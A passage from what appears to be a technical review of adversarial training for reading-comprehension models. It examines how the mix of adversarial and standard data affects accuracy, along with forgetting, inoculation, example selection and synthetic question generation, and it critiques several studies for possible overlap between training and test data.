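Loss(a) = (1 − a) × standard loss + a × adversarial loss

Each loss on the right is an average over examples of that kind. A researcher can also raise *a* without new data by giving some examples more weight. In one experiment, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tripled the weight of training examples that contain a negation. By their count, these were about 5,200 of 13,500 examples (38.5%), and tripling their weight raised their share of the total weight to about 65%.

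The share matters most when the two losses conflict. Suppose a passage has two sentences that might contain the answer, and a model can compare them only by how closely each resembles the question. The closer match has the answer in 90% of the standard examples but in only 10% of the adversarial ones. The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives to the closer match equals its frequency in the mix:

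0.9(1 − a) + 0.1a = 0.9 − 0.8a

When 20% of the training questions are adversarial, picking the closer match gives the right answer on 74% of the training set, so the model still picks it every time. It gets 90% of standard questions and 10% of adversarial ones right, the same as with no adversarial data. Once the adversarial share passes 50%, the model stops picking the closer match, and its accuracy becomes 10% on standard questions and 90% on adversarial ones. A model that can also use the meaning of the sentences can get both kinds right with any mix that includes both.

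A larger share also can't raise the adversarial training loss, as long as training finds the best model for each share. Let S(a) and A(a) be the standard and adversarial losses of the best model for share a, and let b be a larger share. Each model is at least as good as the other at its own share:

(1 − a)S(a) + aA(a) ≤ (1 − a)S(b) + aA(b)

(1 − b)S(b) + bA(b) ≤ (1 − b)S(a) + bA(a)

Multiplying the first line by (1 − b) and the second by (1 − a), then adding them, cancels every S and leaves

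(b − a)(A(b) − A(a)) ≤ 0

Since b is larger than a, A(b) cannot exceed A(a), whatever the model's size. If a model does worse on adversarial test questions as the share of adversarial training data rises, the likely causes are too few examples to generalise from or too little training.

### Three ways to change the share

Suppose a training set has 9,000 standard and 1,000 adversarial examples, a share of 10%. A researcher can raise the share to 50% in three ways:

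| What stays fixed | Standard examples | Adversarial examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard data | 9,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Adversarial data | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

When the adversarial share rises from 10% to 50%, accuracy may change because the amount of data changes too. If the total is fixed, accuracy on standard questions may fall because almost half the standard data is removed. If the amount of standard data is fixed, accuracy may rise because there are nine times as many adversarial examples. If the amount of adversarial data is fixed, the training set becomes very small, and the model may do badly at everything. Reweighting the loss avoids all three problems because it changes the share without adding or removing examples.

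Training time can change too. If a model makes a fixed number of passes through the data (epochs), a larger set means more updates to its parameters. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of unwanted traits that language models learn from poisoned examples, found that adding clean examples to a fixed 600 poisoned ones strengthened the trait, but this also lengthened training. To control for training length, further runs used 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples, which matched the mix of 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean in total size and number of training steps (3,864).

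Removing standard data can greatly reduce accuracy on its own. When Kaushik and colleagues cut their original Natural Questions data from 23,100 questions to 11,300 and added nothing, EM on held-out questions of the same kind fell from 73.5 to 70.6 for RoBERTa and from 73.3 to 66.1 for BERT. When they trained RoBERTa only on 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT, it scored 41.4, which is 29 points lower than with 11,300 original questions. But RoBERTa scored only 51.0 after training on the same number of new standard questions. About two-thirds of the 29-point drop therefore came from replacing the original questions, rather than from the new questions being adversarial.

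### The 80-20 experiment

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh fine-tuned ELECTRA-small for three epochs on each of five mixes of SQuAD and AddSent examples. They then repeated the experiment with more varied adversarial data, adding 715 new examples to the original 1,779. The additions were of four types:

- 217 paraphrase attacks suggest a wrong answer in hedged language. For a question about when the Eiffel Tower was built, one reads "Some might argue it was 1887, though this is debated."
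- 211 entity swaps offer a wrong name from the passage.
- 221 negation attacks mention a wrong answer and deny it.
- 66 numeric attacks give a misleading number or date.

The table shows EM. The last two columns are for training data that includes the added attacks.

| Mix | AddSent | SQuAD | AddSent (added attacks) | SQuAD (added attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 53.99 | 78.16 | not applicable | not applicable |
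| 90-10 | 64.78 | 63.54 | 63.43 | 64.93 |
| 80-20 | 66.57 | 62.85 | 63.48 | 66.60 |
| 70-30 | 50.90 | 50.19 | 51.97 | 53.94 |
| 60-40 | 47.02 | 48.82 | 49.49 | 51.71 |
| 50-50 | 45.62 | 44.87 | 52.13 | 52.20 |

(The paper also gives the 60-40 SQuAD score as 46.75 in a second table.)

With the original data, the 80-20 mix raised the AddSent score by 12.6 points and lowered the SQuAD score by 15.3. When the share of adversarial data exceeded 20%, both scores dropped sharply, and the AddSent score fell below that of the model trained without adversarial data. The added attacks raised the SQuAD score at every mix but lowered the AddSent score at 90-10 and 80-20. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh concluded that ELECTRA-small has too few parameters to learn standard and adversarial patterns together.

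To test this, they trained ELECTRA-base, about eight times as large, on the 80-20 mixes:

| Training data | Small: AddSent | Small: SQuAD | Base: AddSent | Base: SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 53.99 | 78.16 | 68.90 | 85.46 |
| 80-20 | 66.57 | 62.85 | 88.43 | 89.97 |
| 80-20 with added attacks | 63.48 | 66.60 | 86.12 | 87.92 |

The larger model improved on both tests, by 19.5 points on AddSent and 4.5 on SQuAD. The added attacks lowered its scores by about two points on each. Two further training methods, which put extra emphasis on negations and on names of the same type as the answer, raised AddSent EM to 88.93 and 89.89. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh describe 80-20 as the best ratio for both model sizes and advise practitioners to use a larger model before looking for more varied data.

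### Is 80-20 the best mix?

The evidence that the 80-20 mix is better than 90-10 is weak. On the original data, 80-20 scored 1.8 points higher on AddSent and 0.7 lower on SQuAD. With the added attacks, the two mixes differed on AddSent by 0.05 points, or about one question. Each mix has only one reported score, so random variation between runs could easily reverse the order. On ELECTRA-base, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh ran only 80-20, so there is no evidence that another mix would have done worse.

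The collapse above 20% is too large to be noise, but a lack of parameters doesn't explain it well. If ELECTRA-small had been too small to fit both kinds of data, it would have gained accuracy on AddSent and lost accuracy on SQuAD as the AddSent share rose, but it lost accuracy on both. Jia and Liang's BiDAF was even smaller, yet training on a mix that was about half adversarial raised its F1 by 35.6 points on AddSent and lowered it by only 0.7 on SQuAD.

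BiDAF, however, was trained on all of SQuAD's training questions, and ELECTRA-small was probably trained on far fewer. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh give sizes only for the 80-20 mix. If they used all 1,779 adversarial examples in every mix, the 90-10 set had 17,790 examples, the 80-20 set 8,895 and the 50-50 set 3,558, compared with 87,599 in SQuAD's full training set. A shortage of data would explain why both scores fell together, and why the SQuAD score fell by 14.6 points from the SQuAD-only model to the 90-10 mix but by only 0.7 more when the adversarial share doubled to 20%. It also fits the effect of the added attacks, which under this design would have made every training set about 40% larger.

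The 90-10 result fits less well, since that set would have been twice as large as the 80-20 set, yet the model trained on it scored less than a point higher on SQuAD. Training a model on the same number of SQuAD questions and no adversarial ones would separate the effect of size from that of the adversarial share, but the study reports no such control.

A shortage of data may also explain why the larger model, ELECTRA-base, did better. Larger pretrained models usually need fewer task examples, as Liu, Lee and colleagues found when they cut SQuAD to 10,000 questions, so ELECTRA-base may have learned more from the small training set. This explanation doesn't require a conflict between standard and adversarial patterns.

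### Possible overlap between training and test questions

ELECTRA-base's SQuAD score of 89.97 is surprisingly high for so little data. RoBERTa-large scored 87.0 with the full training set in Liu, Lee and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough, but a smaller model wouldn't normally do better on less data.

The reason may be that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on the same questions they used for testing. They report 10,570 SQuAD examples in the 80-20 mix with added attacks. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) lists the same number as the size of SQuAD's development set, which researchers normally keep for testing and which Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also tested on.

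The dataset-hosting site Hugging Face lists 3,560 AddSent items on its page *squad adversarial*. Its *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* places all of them in a validation split, with no training split. The 1,779 training examples are almost exactly half of these items, so the other half was probably the test set. The reported scores support this, since 15 of the 16 AddSent scores equal a whole number of correct answers out of 1,780, rounded to two decimals. For example, 88.43% is 1,574 out of 1,780. Fewer than one in five two-decimal percentages would fit by chance.

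Randomly splitting AddSent in half can put versions of the same question in both halves, because one question can appear several times with different distractors. If a question has four versions, a given test version has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of having at least one of the other three in the training half. A model could then reproduce the answer it learned in training and ignore the distractor. Jia and Liang took AddSent's questions from SQuAD's development set, so training on that set would also expose the model to every AddSent question and its correct answer.

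All of this is inference from the numbers, since the paper doesn't describe how the data was split. Elsewhere it gives 10,570 as the size of the whole 80-20 mix, so the figure could be a mistake. ELECTRA-small's low SQuAD scores don't obviously suggest that it memorised answers, although a small model may memorise little in three epochs. If the overlap is real, the comparison of model sizes partly measures how well each model memorised test questions.

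The baselines are uncertain too. ELECTRA-base's score of 68.90 before adversarial training is the only AddSent score that can't come from a test set of 1,780 items, but it can come from the full 3,560. The 19.5-point gain may therefore be the difference between scores on two different test sets. ELECTRA-small's baseline EM is 41.3 in the error analysis (2,089 mistakes in 3,560 items) but 53.99 in the ratio experiment. That difference is as large as the gain from 80-20 training.

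Even without any overlap, the experiment would provide little evidence about robustness to other attacks, since a model can do well on AddSent by avoiding answers from the last sentence. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh acknowledge that they tested no other adversarial dataset and suggest AddOneSent and AdversarialQA for future work. Without such a test, it is also hard to judge the added attacks, since their main benefit might be on distractors unlike AddSent's.

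### Ratio experiments with other kinds of adversarial example

The best share may depend on what the adversarial examples are. Li and colleagues tried shares of up to 40% with attacks that mostly change the wording of the passage. Their own method, QA-Attack, works in three steps:

1. It scores each word of the passage in two ways. One score is the attention the model pays to the word while answering. The other is the fall in the log probability of the answer when the word is missing, log P(answer | passage) − log P(answer | passage without the word).
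2. It adds the two scores, after scaling them to be comparable, and selects the highest-scoring words, normally five.
3. It hides each selected word, has BERT suggest replacements that fit the sentence, and keeps the change that misleads the model most.

QA-Attack lowered the F1 of T5, a model that writes its answers instead of marking a span, from 88.9 on ordinary SQuAD questions to 4.7.

Li and colleagues then retrained T5 on SQuAD with different proportions of attacked examples. Accuracy on standard questions rose slightly at shares below 30% and fell at higher shares. Robustness to the attacks improved at every step from 0% to 40%. The journal version, Li et al. (2026), reports the same threshold, and in both versions Li and colleagues conclude that researchers have to find the best ratio by experiment. T5's robustness was still rising at shares where ELECTRA-small's AddSent score had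 collapsed, which is further evidence against a general limit at 20%.

Faulty adversarial examples may explain part of the decline on standard questions. In one published example, QA-Attack changes "Richard I of Normandy" to "William I of Normandy" in a passage about who ruled the duchy, so the original answer is no longer correct. If many adversarial examples have this problem, raising the share of adversarial data also raises the share of wrong answers in the training set.

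A Stanford student project found no decline even at 50%. Lee, in *Improving Out-of-Domain Question Answering Performance with Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 150,000 questions from SQuAD, NewsQA and Natural Questions. The adversarial examples contain no new text. The program takes the vectors that represent the words and moves them a small distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

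perturbation = ε × g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vectors, and ε is the step size. The table gives accuracy on questions from three unfamiliar datasets.

| Original to adversarial | Adversarial share | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 0% | 31.68 | 47.10 |
| 4-to-1 | 20% | 36.13 | 50.51 |
| 2-to-1 | 33% | 36.39 | 52.20 |
| 4-to-3 | 43% | 36.39 | 50.94 |
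| 1-to-1 | 50% | 36.39 | 51.77 |

On the 382-question test, the four mixes differed in EM by at most one question. All four were 17 or 18 questions ahead of ordinary training, which is a larger difference, but the sample is still small. Accuracy on the familiar datasets didn't fall at any ratio. The mixed objective may explain this. A tiny change to the word vectors leaves the question, passage and answer as they were, so learning to resist it rarely conflicts with answering standard questions. The result is weak evidence about distractors or questions that people write.

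In natural language inference, training can work even when 80% of the data is adversarial. *VAULT* (2025) takes a model already trained to judge whether one statement follows from another and fine-tunes it on generated adversarial examples. Training only on these made the model worse at its original task. Adding one original example for every four adversarial ones gave most of the benefit, and adding more brought only small gains. This ratio is the reverse of an 80-20 split between original and adversarial data, perhaps because the model had already learned the task and needed few original examples to retain it.

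### Shares in other studies

The earlier experiments each used only one or two shares of adversarial data, but together they cover 10% to 50%. The table compares each model with the same model trained only on its standard data.

| Study and model | Adversarial share | Standard data in the mix | Change on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartolo and colleagues, RoBERTa | about 10% | All | +0.2 to +0.4 F1 |
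| Wang and Bansal, extended BiDAF | 20% | All | −1.2 F1 |
| Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, ELECTRA-small | about 20% | Probably an eighth or less | −15.3 EM |
| Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, ELECTRA-base | about 20% | Probably an eighth or less | +4.5 EM |
| Bartolo and colleagues, RoBERTa | about 26% | All | +0.6 F1 |
| Kaushik and colleagues, RoBERTa | 33% | All | −0.9 EM |
| Jia and Liang, BiDAF | about 50% | All | −0.7 F1 |

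The loss of accuracy on standard questions does not grow with the share of adversarial data. Every model trained on all of its standard data stayed within about a point of its original score, including the one with the highest adversarial share. The only large drop was in ELECTRA-small, whose training set probably lacked most of the standard data. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models, attacks and metrics differ, but it suggests that keeping the standard data matters more than keeping the adversarial share low.

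When Bartolo and colleagues replaced all of RoBERTa's standard training questions with adversarial ones, its accuracy on SQuAD fell by at most 12.4 EM points. ELECTRA-small lost more than that when 20% of its training data was adversarial.

Part of even these small losses may not be caused by the adversarial questions. RoBERTa's loss in the randomised study falls from 0.9 points to 0.4 when the comparison is with a model trained on the same number of added standard questions. In the same comparison, ELECTRA's loss falls from 1.5 points to 0.9, and BERT's 1.1-point loss disappears.

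### When the gain is worth the loss

Whether a given trade is worthwhile depends on how many adversarial inputs the model will face in use. Let p be the fraction of inputs that are adversarial, L the accuracy the model loses on standard inputs, and G the accuracy it gains on adversarial ones. Adversarial training raises overall accuracy if

pG > (1 − p)L

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G)

The break-even rate is the share of adversarial inputs above which adversarial training raises a model's average score. Wang and Bansal's model lost 1.16 F1 points on SQuAD after training on their varied distractors and gained 34.50 on AddSent, so its break-even rate is 1.16 / (1.16 + 34.50), or about 3%. ELECTRA-small at 80-20 lost 15.31 points and gained 12.58, so more than half of its inputs would have to be adversarial for the training to raise its average score.

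| Model and training data | Standard test | Adversarial test | L | G | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended BiDAF, varied distractors | SQuAD | AddSent | 1.16 | 34.50 | 3% |
| Extended BiDAF, varied distractors | SQuAD | AddSentMod | 1.16 | 35.10 | 3% |
| Extended BiDAF, AddSent distractors | SQuAD | AddSent | 0.89 | 37.10 | 2% |
| Extended BiDAF, AddSent distractors | SQuAD | AddSentMod | 0.89 | 4.89 | 15% |
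| RoBERTa, fooling questions added | Natural Questions | RoBERTa set | 0.9 | 9.5 | 9% |
| RoBERTa, fooling questions added | MRQA average | RoBERTa set | 4.4 | 9.5 | 32% |
| ELECTRA-small, 80-20 | SQuAD | AddSent | 15.31 | 12.58 | 55% |

The break-even rate depends heavily on the choice of tests. If attackers use AddSent itself, ordinary AddSent training looks slightly better than training on varied distractors, with a break-even rate of 2% against 3%. If attackers move the distractor and change the fake answers, the rate for ordinary AddSent training rises to 15%, while the rate for varied distractors stays at 3%. The choice of standard test matters as much, since the rate for the RoBERTa model from the randomised study is 9% if ordinary users ask the kind of question it was trained on, but 32% if their questions resemble the MRQA datasets.

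The same calculation shows why no single mix is best for every use. For ELECTRA-small, training on SQuAD alone gives the highest overall accuracy when fewer than about 55% of inputs are adversarial, and the 80-20 mix is best above that share. The 90-10 mix is never the best of the three. ELECTRA-base and Bartolo and colleagues' RoBERTa have no break-even rate, because their reported scores rose on both kinds of question.

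AddSent's worst-case scoring makes these rates lower than they would be against a weaker attacker. G is the gain against an attacker who can try several sentences and keep the most damaging one. An attacker with only one attempt would do less harm to an ordinary model, so adversarial training would have less room to improve it.

The formula also weights all errors equally. If a wrong answer to an adversarial input does c times as much harm as a wrong answer to a standard one, the break-even rate becomes L / (L + cG). With c = 10, ELECTRA-small's rate falls from 55% to 11%, which could justify the 80-20 mix for a system that attackers often target.

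## How many adversarial examples are needed, and when to add them

Most of the experiments so far mixed adversarial examples with standard data from the start of fine-tuning. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on SQuAD first and then on adversarial examples alone. A few hundred examples can then have a large effect, but the model usually loses some accuracy on standard questions.

### Why a second round of training causes forgetting

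When a model trains on a mixture of standard and adversarial examples, the standard examples always contribute to the training loss. If it trains on adversarial examples alone in a second round, the loss no longer includes standard examples. Parameter updates that lower the adversarial loss can then reduce standard accuracy, and training won't correct the drop. Researchers call this drop catastrophic forgetting.

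This also explains why a second round needs so few examples. In a second round, all of the loss comes from the adversarial examples. If 400 of them are instead mixed with SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, they make up less than 0.5% of the loss and may have almost no effect on the model.

In theory, the first steps of the second round should cost little. The model starts near a minimum of the standard loss, where small changes to the parameters barely matter. If training then moves each parameter i by an amount dᵢ, the standard loss rises by roughly

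½ Σᵢ hᵢ dᵢ²

where hᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of that parameter. (This ignores interactions between parameters.) Doubling every movement quadruples the damage, so the cost depends on how far training moves the model, not just on how many examples it uses.

Models also forget when they are fine-tuned on data that isn't adversarial. In *Forget Me Not*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2019) trained QANet on SQuAD and then fine-tuned it on web-search questions about a single subject. Its F1 on SQuAD fell least after the largest set, from 80.47 to 62.92 with 22,134 biomedical questions, compared with 56.32 after 3,522 questions about film and 39.13 after 3,021 about computing. Answers in the computing set averaged 18.9 words, so the model may have learned to mark spans far longer than SQuAD's. But the loss was also large for film, where answers averaged only 6.5 words.

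Xu and colleagues wanted remedies for people who no longer have the original data. They added a penalty for moving away from the old parameters θ*:

Loss = loss on the new data + λ × distance(θ, θ*)

One version of the distance weights all parameters equally. Another, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes more in the parameters that matter most for SQuAD, roughly in line with the hᵢ in the formula above. Combining several penalties raised SQuAD F1 from 39.13 to 51.84 after training on the computing questions, but only from 62.92 to 65.54 after training on the biomedical ones. A method that keeps 256 SQuAD examples and corrects updates that conflict with them reached 43.49 and 63.22, respectively.

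Anyone who still has the standard data can mix some of it into the second round, a method called replay. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. Replay also works for recent language models. In *InstructReplay* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on new facts lowered models' scores by at least 28 points on each benchmark that requires written answers. With one replayed sequence for each new one, no general benchmark score fell by more than 3 points on average.

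### Inoculation with a few hundred examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used a short second round to find out why a model fails on an adversarial test. By analogy with a vaccine, they gave the model a small dose of the data that defeats it:

1. They trained a model on standard data and measured the gap between its standard and adversarial test scores.
2. They fine-tuned it on a small number of adversarial examples, stopping when its score on standard development questions had not improved for five epochs.
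3. They measured both test scores again.

They distinguish three outcomes:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap closes and the standard score holds | The original training data lacked variety, and the model can handle the new examples once it has seen a few |
| Neither score changes | The model has a weakness that a little more data does not fix |
| The standard score falls, whatever happens to the adversarial score | The two datasets conflict, for example because a cue that works in one misleads in the other |

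All three outcomes occurred in their experiments, several of which used natural language inference. Adding the words "and true is true" to a statement lowered the models' accuracy, but training on 100 such examples closed over 90% of one model's gap with little loss of standard accuracy. Misspellings produced the second outcome. On questions about quantities, training on 100 examples closed one model's gap completely, but its standard accuracy fell substantially.

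A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Three rules based on where "more than" and "less than" appear give the right answer to 82% of the quantity questions. A closed gap can therefore mean that the model has learned patterns in how the people or program wrote the test.

Adversarial SQuAD produced the third outcome. Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of BiDAF's gap but lowered its performance on standard SQuAD by 7%, and QANet behaved similarly. This is probably because the models learned the familiar shortcut of ignoring the last sentence. Liu and colleagues tried sets of up to 1,000 examples. Each set contained all the smaller ones, so a difference between two sizes can't come from drawing a completely different sample.

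The 7% loss may be larger than it had to be. For each set size, the reported result comes from whichever of four learning rates gave the best adversarial score, a criterion that doesn't measure forgetting. A higher rate moves the parameters further in each update, and may well have improved performance on the distractors slightly while greatly reducing it on standard questions.

Jia and Liang's BiDAF, which was trained on a mixture from the start, closed about 87% of its gap on AddSent and lost only 0.7 F1 points on SQuAD. This appears to favor mixing, but they used roughly 200 times as many distractor examples, and neither study shows how much of the difference comes from the order of training. A direct test would train three models on the same 400 examples: one on the examples alone in a second round, one in a second round with SQuAD replayed, and one on a mixture from the start with extra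 weight on them. A fourth model, fine-tuned on 400 standard questions from another source, would show how much forgetting new data causes even when it isn't adversarial.

### Choosing the most ambiguous examples

If a second round uses only a few hundred examples, it may matter which ones. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, chose those on which a model kept changing its mind. They trained an ELECTRA-small model on the adversarial set for five epochs and recorded its F1 on every example after each one. An example with scores F₁ to F₅ and mean F̄ has a variance of

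(1/5) Σₜ (Fₜ − F̄)²

An example's variance is zero if the model always gets the same score on it, and 0.24 if the scores are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The examples with the highest variance count as the most ambiguous.

They then fine-tuned a model trained only on SQuAD for one epoch on between 100 and 700 examples. These came from AddOneSent, the adversarial version with one randomly chosen distractor. Only 728 of its 1,787 items contain a distractor, so they compared three selection methods: the most ambiguous items, a random sample of all items, and a random sample of those with distractors. To detect the last-sentence shortcut, they tested each model on the same passages with the sentences shuffled. The table gives F1 for the best model from each method.

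| Selection | Examples | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddOneSent, shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 0 | 86.32 | 71.02 | 69.05 | 49.84 |
| Random | 700 | 84.24 | 81.33 | 73.93 | 48.00 |
| Distractors only | 700 | 83.32 | 82.13 | 75.73 | 45.35 |
| Most ambiguous | 500 | 83.61 | 83.38 | 76.03 | 46.90 |

With 500 ambiguous examples, the score on AddOneSent came within 1.5 points of the score on SQuAD. Larger random samples eventually lowered the score on passages with shuffled sentences, which suggests that the model was learning where distractors usually are. The score kept rising with the other two selection methods, but all three models gained much less on shuffled passages than on ordinary ones. Training on ambiguous examples raised the score by 12.4 points on ordinary AddOneSent passages and 7.0 on shuffled ones, compared with 10.3 and 4.9 for random selection.

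It isn't clear that ambiguity itself helped. A random sample of 700 has only about 285 distractors, and many of the most ambiguous examples contain one. Selecting for distractors alone did almost as well on shuffled passages. Comparing equal numbers of ambiguous and randomly chosen distractor examples would separate the two effects.

Chen and Tanrikulu conclude that their method lowers scores on other benchmarks less than either alternative does. Their results support this only for the comparison with distractors-only selection. The randomly inoculated model lost less than theirs on both SQuAD (2.1 points against 2.7) and TriviaQA (1.8 against 2.9).

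A more serious problem is that they report accuracy on the full adversarial set and don't mention holding any of it out, so the training examples were probably among the test questions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's training and test data may have overlapped in a similar way. The original model answered 36% of the items incorrectly, so a random sample of 700 would include about 255 of its errors. Correcting only those would raise EM by 14 points, more than the 11 points the model gained. The model probably couldn't memorise that many answers in one epoch, but memorisation could account for some of the gain. The shuffled test can't rule this out because it uses the same questions. Every method lowered the score on TriviaQA, which has no such overlap.

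The method also doesn't reduce the amount of annotation needed, because the model has to train on the whole labelled set before anyone can tell which examples are ambiguous.

### When more examples stop helping

A large number of examples doesn't help much if they all follow one pattern. *Power in Numbers* (2024) trained an ELECTRA-small model on SQuAD's training set with one distractor added at the end of each passage. The model's F1 was below 35 on passages with two or more distractors at the end, and below 26 when the distractors came first. A model that has learned to skip only the last sentence would fail this way, because a second distractor is just above that sentence.

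Training with four or five distractors at the end of each passage raised F1 above 75 on all the tests with distractors at the end, and above 70 on most of the tests with distractors at the start. The passages and questions were the same, so the improvement came from the extra sentences. All the models trained on distractors did worse than the original model on ordinary SQuAD passages.

Human-written questions vary more, but they also have diminishing returns. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* tests RoBERTa trained on different amounts of AdversarialQA. The F1 score began to level off at about 5,000 to 6,000 questions, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added only 0.5 points.

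Much larger sets could still bring useful gains. At a constant 0.5 points per 2,000 questions, 20,000 more would add five points. Bartolo and colleagues' RoBERTa gained between 3.5 and 6.8 points when its training data grew by 20,000 questions, from SQuAD plus the RoBERTa set to SQuAD plus all three sets. Quantity alone could therefore explain that improvement, although the gain per question would normally keep falling.

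### Generating hundreds of thousands of questions

Paying people for 20,000 more questions is expensive, so the same 2021 paper describes a program that learns to imitate them. It turned AdversarialQA's 30,000 training questions into 380,785 new ones in four steps, with a fifth for training:

1. **Passage choice.** The program uses SQuAD's 18,891 training passages. The question generator had trained on only 2,596 of them, so most are new to it. A larger version adds Wikipedia passages from outside SQuAD, after removing the 0.3% that share a run of eight words with the test data.
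2. **Answer selection.** A RoBERTa model estimates which spans a person might choose as an answer.
3. **Question generation.** BART, a pretrained text generator, receives a passage and an answer and writes a question to match. It had first trained on AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages.
4. **Filtering and relabelling.** Six question-answering models, trained with different random seeds, answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the program keeps it. Otherwise, if at least two agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. If no two agree, the program discards the question.
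5. **Training order.** A new RoBERTa model trains first on the synthetic questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

In step 2, the probability that the span from word i to word j is a suitable answer is

P(i, j) = σ(sᵢ · eⱼ / √d)

Here sᵢ and eⱼ are vectors for the start and end words, d is their length, and σ converts any number into a probability. Unlike softmax probabilities, these don't have to sum to one, so the model can select overlapping answers such as "Santa Clara" and "Santa Clara, California".

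The generated questions reflected the style of the generator's training data. Given a passage about the actors who played the Master in *Doctor Who* and the answer "Derek Jacobi", a version trained only on SQuAD generated a question about who portrayed the Master in a particular 2007 episode. A version trained on AdversarialQA generated one about whether Jacobi or John Simm played him first, which requires a comparison. Harder questions were also invalid more often. In samples of 30, 77% of the questions from the AdversarialQA version were valid, compared with 93% when the training data also included SQuAD.

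The quality of the questions mattered more than their number. RoBERTa scored 33.5 F1 on the RoBERTa set when trained on 87,000 questions whose answers came from the answer selector, and 24.1 when trained on the same number whose answers were only names and similar expressions. Relabelling had an even larger effect. It reduced the number of synthetic questions from 393,164 to 380,785 but raised the score from 32.4 to 45.9 on the RoBERTa set and from 82.0 to 87.0 on SQuAD.

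However, relabelling also teaches the new model to copy the combined judgement of six trained models, which might help with any kind of question. Showing that the adversarial style matters would require repeating the full procedure with a generator trained only on standard questions. A partial comparison, made before relabelling, used 87,598 questions from each generator. On the RoBERTa set, questions from the SQuAD-only generator gave a score of 22.3, and those from the generator trained on both sources gave 28.8.

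### What the synthetic questions improved

The table gives average F1 over AdversarialQA's three test sets and over the twelve MRQA datasets, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows how often people fooled the model in the live test.

| RoBERTa's training data | AdversarialQA | MRQA | Fooled in live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 44.6 | 60.3 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD + AdversarialQA | 63.9 | 64.2 | 17.6% |
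| The same + 380,785 synthetic questions | 67.4 | 66.0 | 8.8% |
| The same + about 1.9 million synthetic questions | 67.6 | 66.0 | 12.3% |

The paper's largest training set produced its main result on AdversarialQA, a gain of 3.7 F1 points over the best model trained without synthetic data. The smaller synthetic set gained 3.5 points, so five times as many questions added only 0.2. Workers also fooled the model trained on the larger set more often (12.3% of the time, compared with 8.8%), but about 30 workers tested each model, so the difference could be chance.

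The fall from 17.6% to 8.8% is better supported. Workers found about 124 confirmed errors when they asked the model trained without synthetic data 798 questions, and about 55 when they asked the model trained with it 820 questions. On the fixed RoBERTa set, synthetic data reduced wrong answers, measured by exact match, by only 9%. One possible reason is that a fixed test keeps its ambiguous questions and awkward answer boundaries, which training cannot remove, whereas an expert checked each error in the live test.

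The MRQA scores show where the synthetic questions helped:

| Test data (F1) | SQuAD | + AdversarialQA | + 380,785 synthetic | + 1.9 million synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 90.4 | 90.2 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| NewsQA | 57.5 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 63.1 |
| TriviaQA | 69.0 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 65.5 |
| SearchQA | 20.8 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 34.3 |
| HotpotQA | 68.9 | 72.0 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Natural Questions | 58.5 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
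| BioASQ | 68.6 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| DROP | 52.7 | 68.4 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| DuoRC | 60.3 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| RACE | 47.8 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| RelationExtraction | 84.4 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| TextbookQA | 44.2 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 50.2 |

Synthetic data improved the best score on all of the twelve datasets except TriviaQA, BioASQ and DuoRC, though on Natural Questions the gain was only 0.1. The extra Wikipedia passages helped most on SearchQA and NewsQA but lowered the score on TriviaQA by 4.7 points and on DuoRC by 4.1, compared with the smaller synthetic set.

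The human-written questions in AdversarialQA had already raised the average by four points, with more than half of that gain coming from DROP and Natural Questions. All these gains are measured against adding no extra questions. The randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues found that adding the same number of standard questions could help even more, and the synthetic experiment has no such control.

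Using a better pretrained model can help as much as adding synthetic data. ELECTRA-large, trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA without synthetic questions, scored 58.0 on the RoBERTa set, the same as RoBERTa trained with 380,785 synthetic questions. Adding those questions to ELECTRA's training data raised its score to 61.0, in a single run. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues found that ELECTRA also resisted AddSent's distractors considerably better than RoBERTa when both were trained only on SQuAD.

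### Early or late

The experiment with synthetic questions is one of the few to compare training orders. Training on synthetic questions first and human-written ones second worked only slightly better than mixing all the data together, and the paper gives no figures for the difference. The second round included all of SQuAD, so the model was unlikely to forget how to answer standard questions. Putting the human-written data last may also have corrected errors the model learned from faulty synthetic answers.

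This doesn't show that a second round on adversarial questions alone would work as well as a mixture. Evidence from pretraining somewhat supports adding data early. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, language models that saw text from a specialised field during pretraining kept an advantage over models that saw it only later, even when the later training replayed general text. Replay can help with the new task as well as the old one. The same paper cites 2026 work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general data made training on the target task up to about twice as data-efficient. However, specialised text is quite different from adversarial questions and may not conflict with standard data in the same way.

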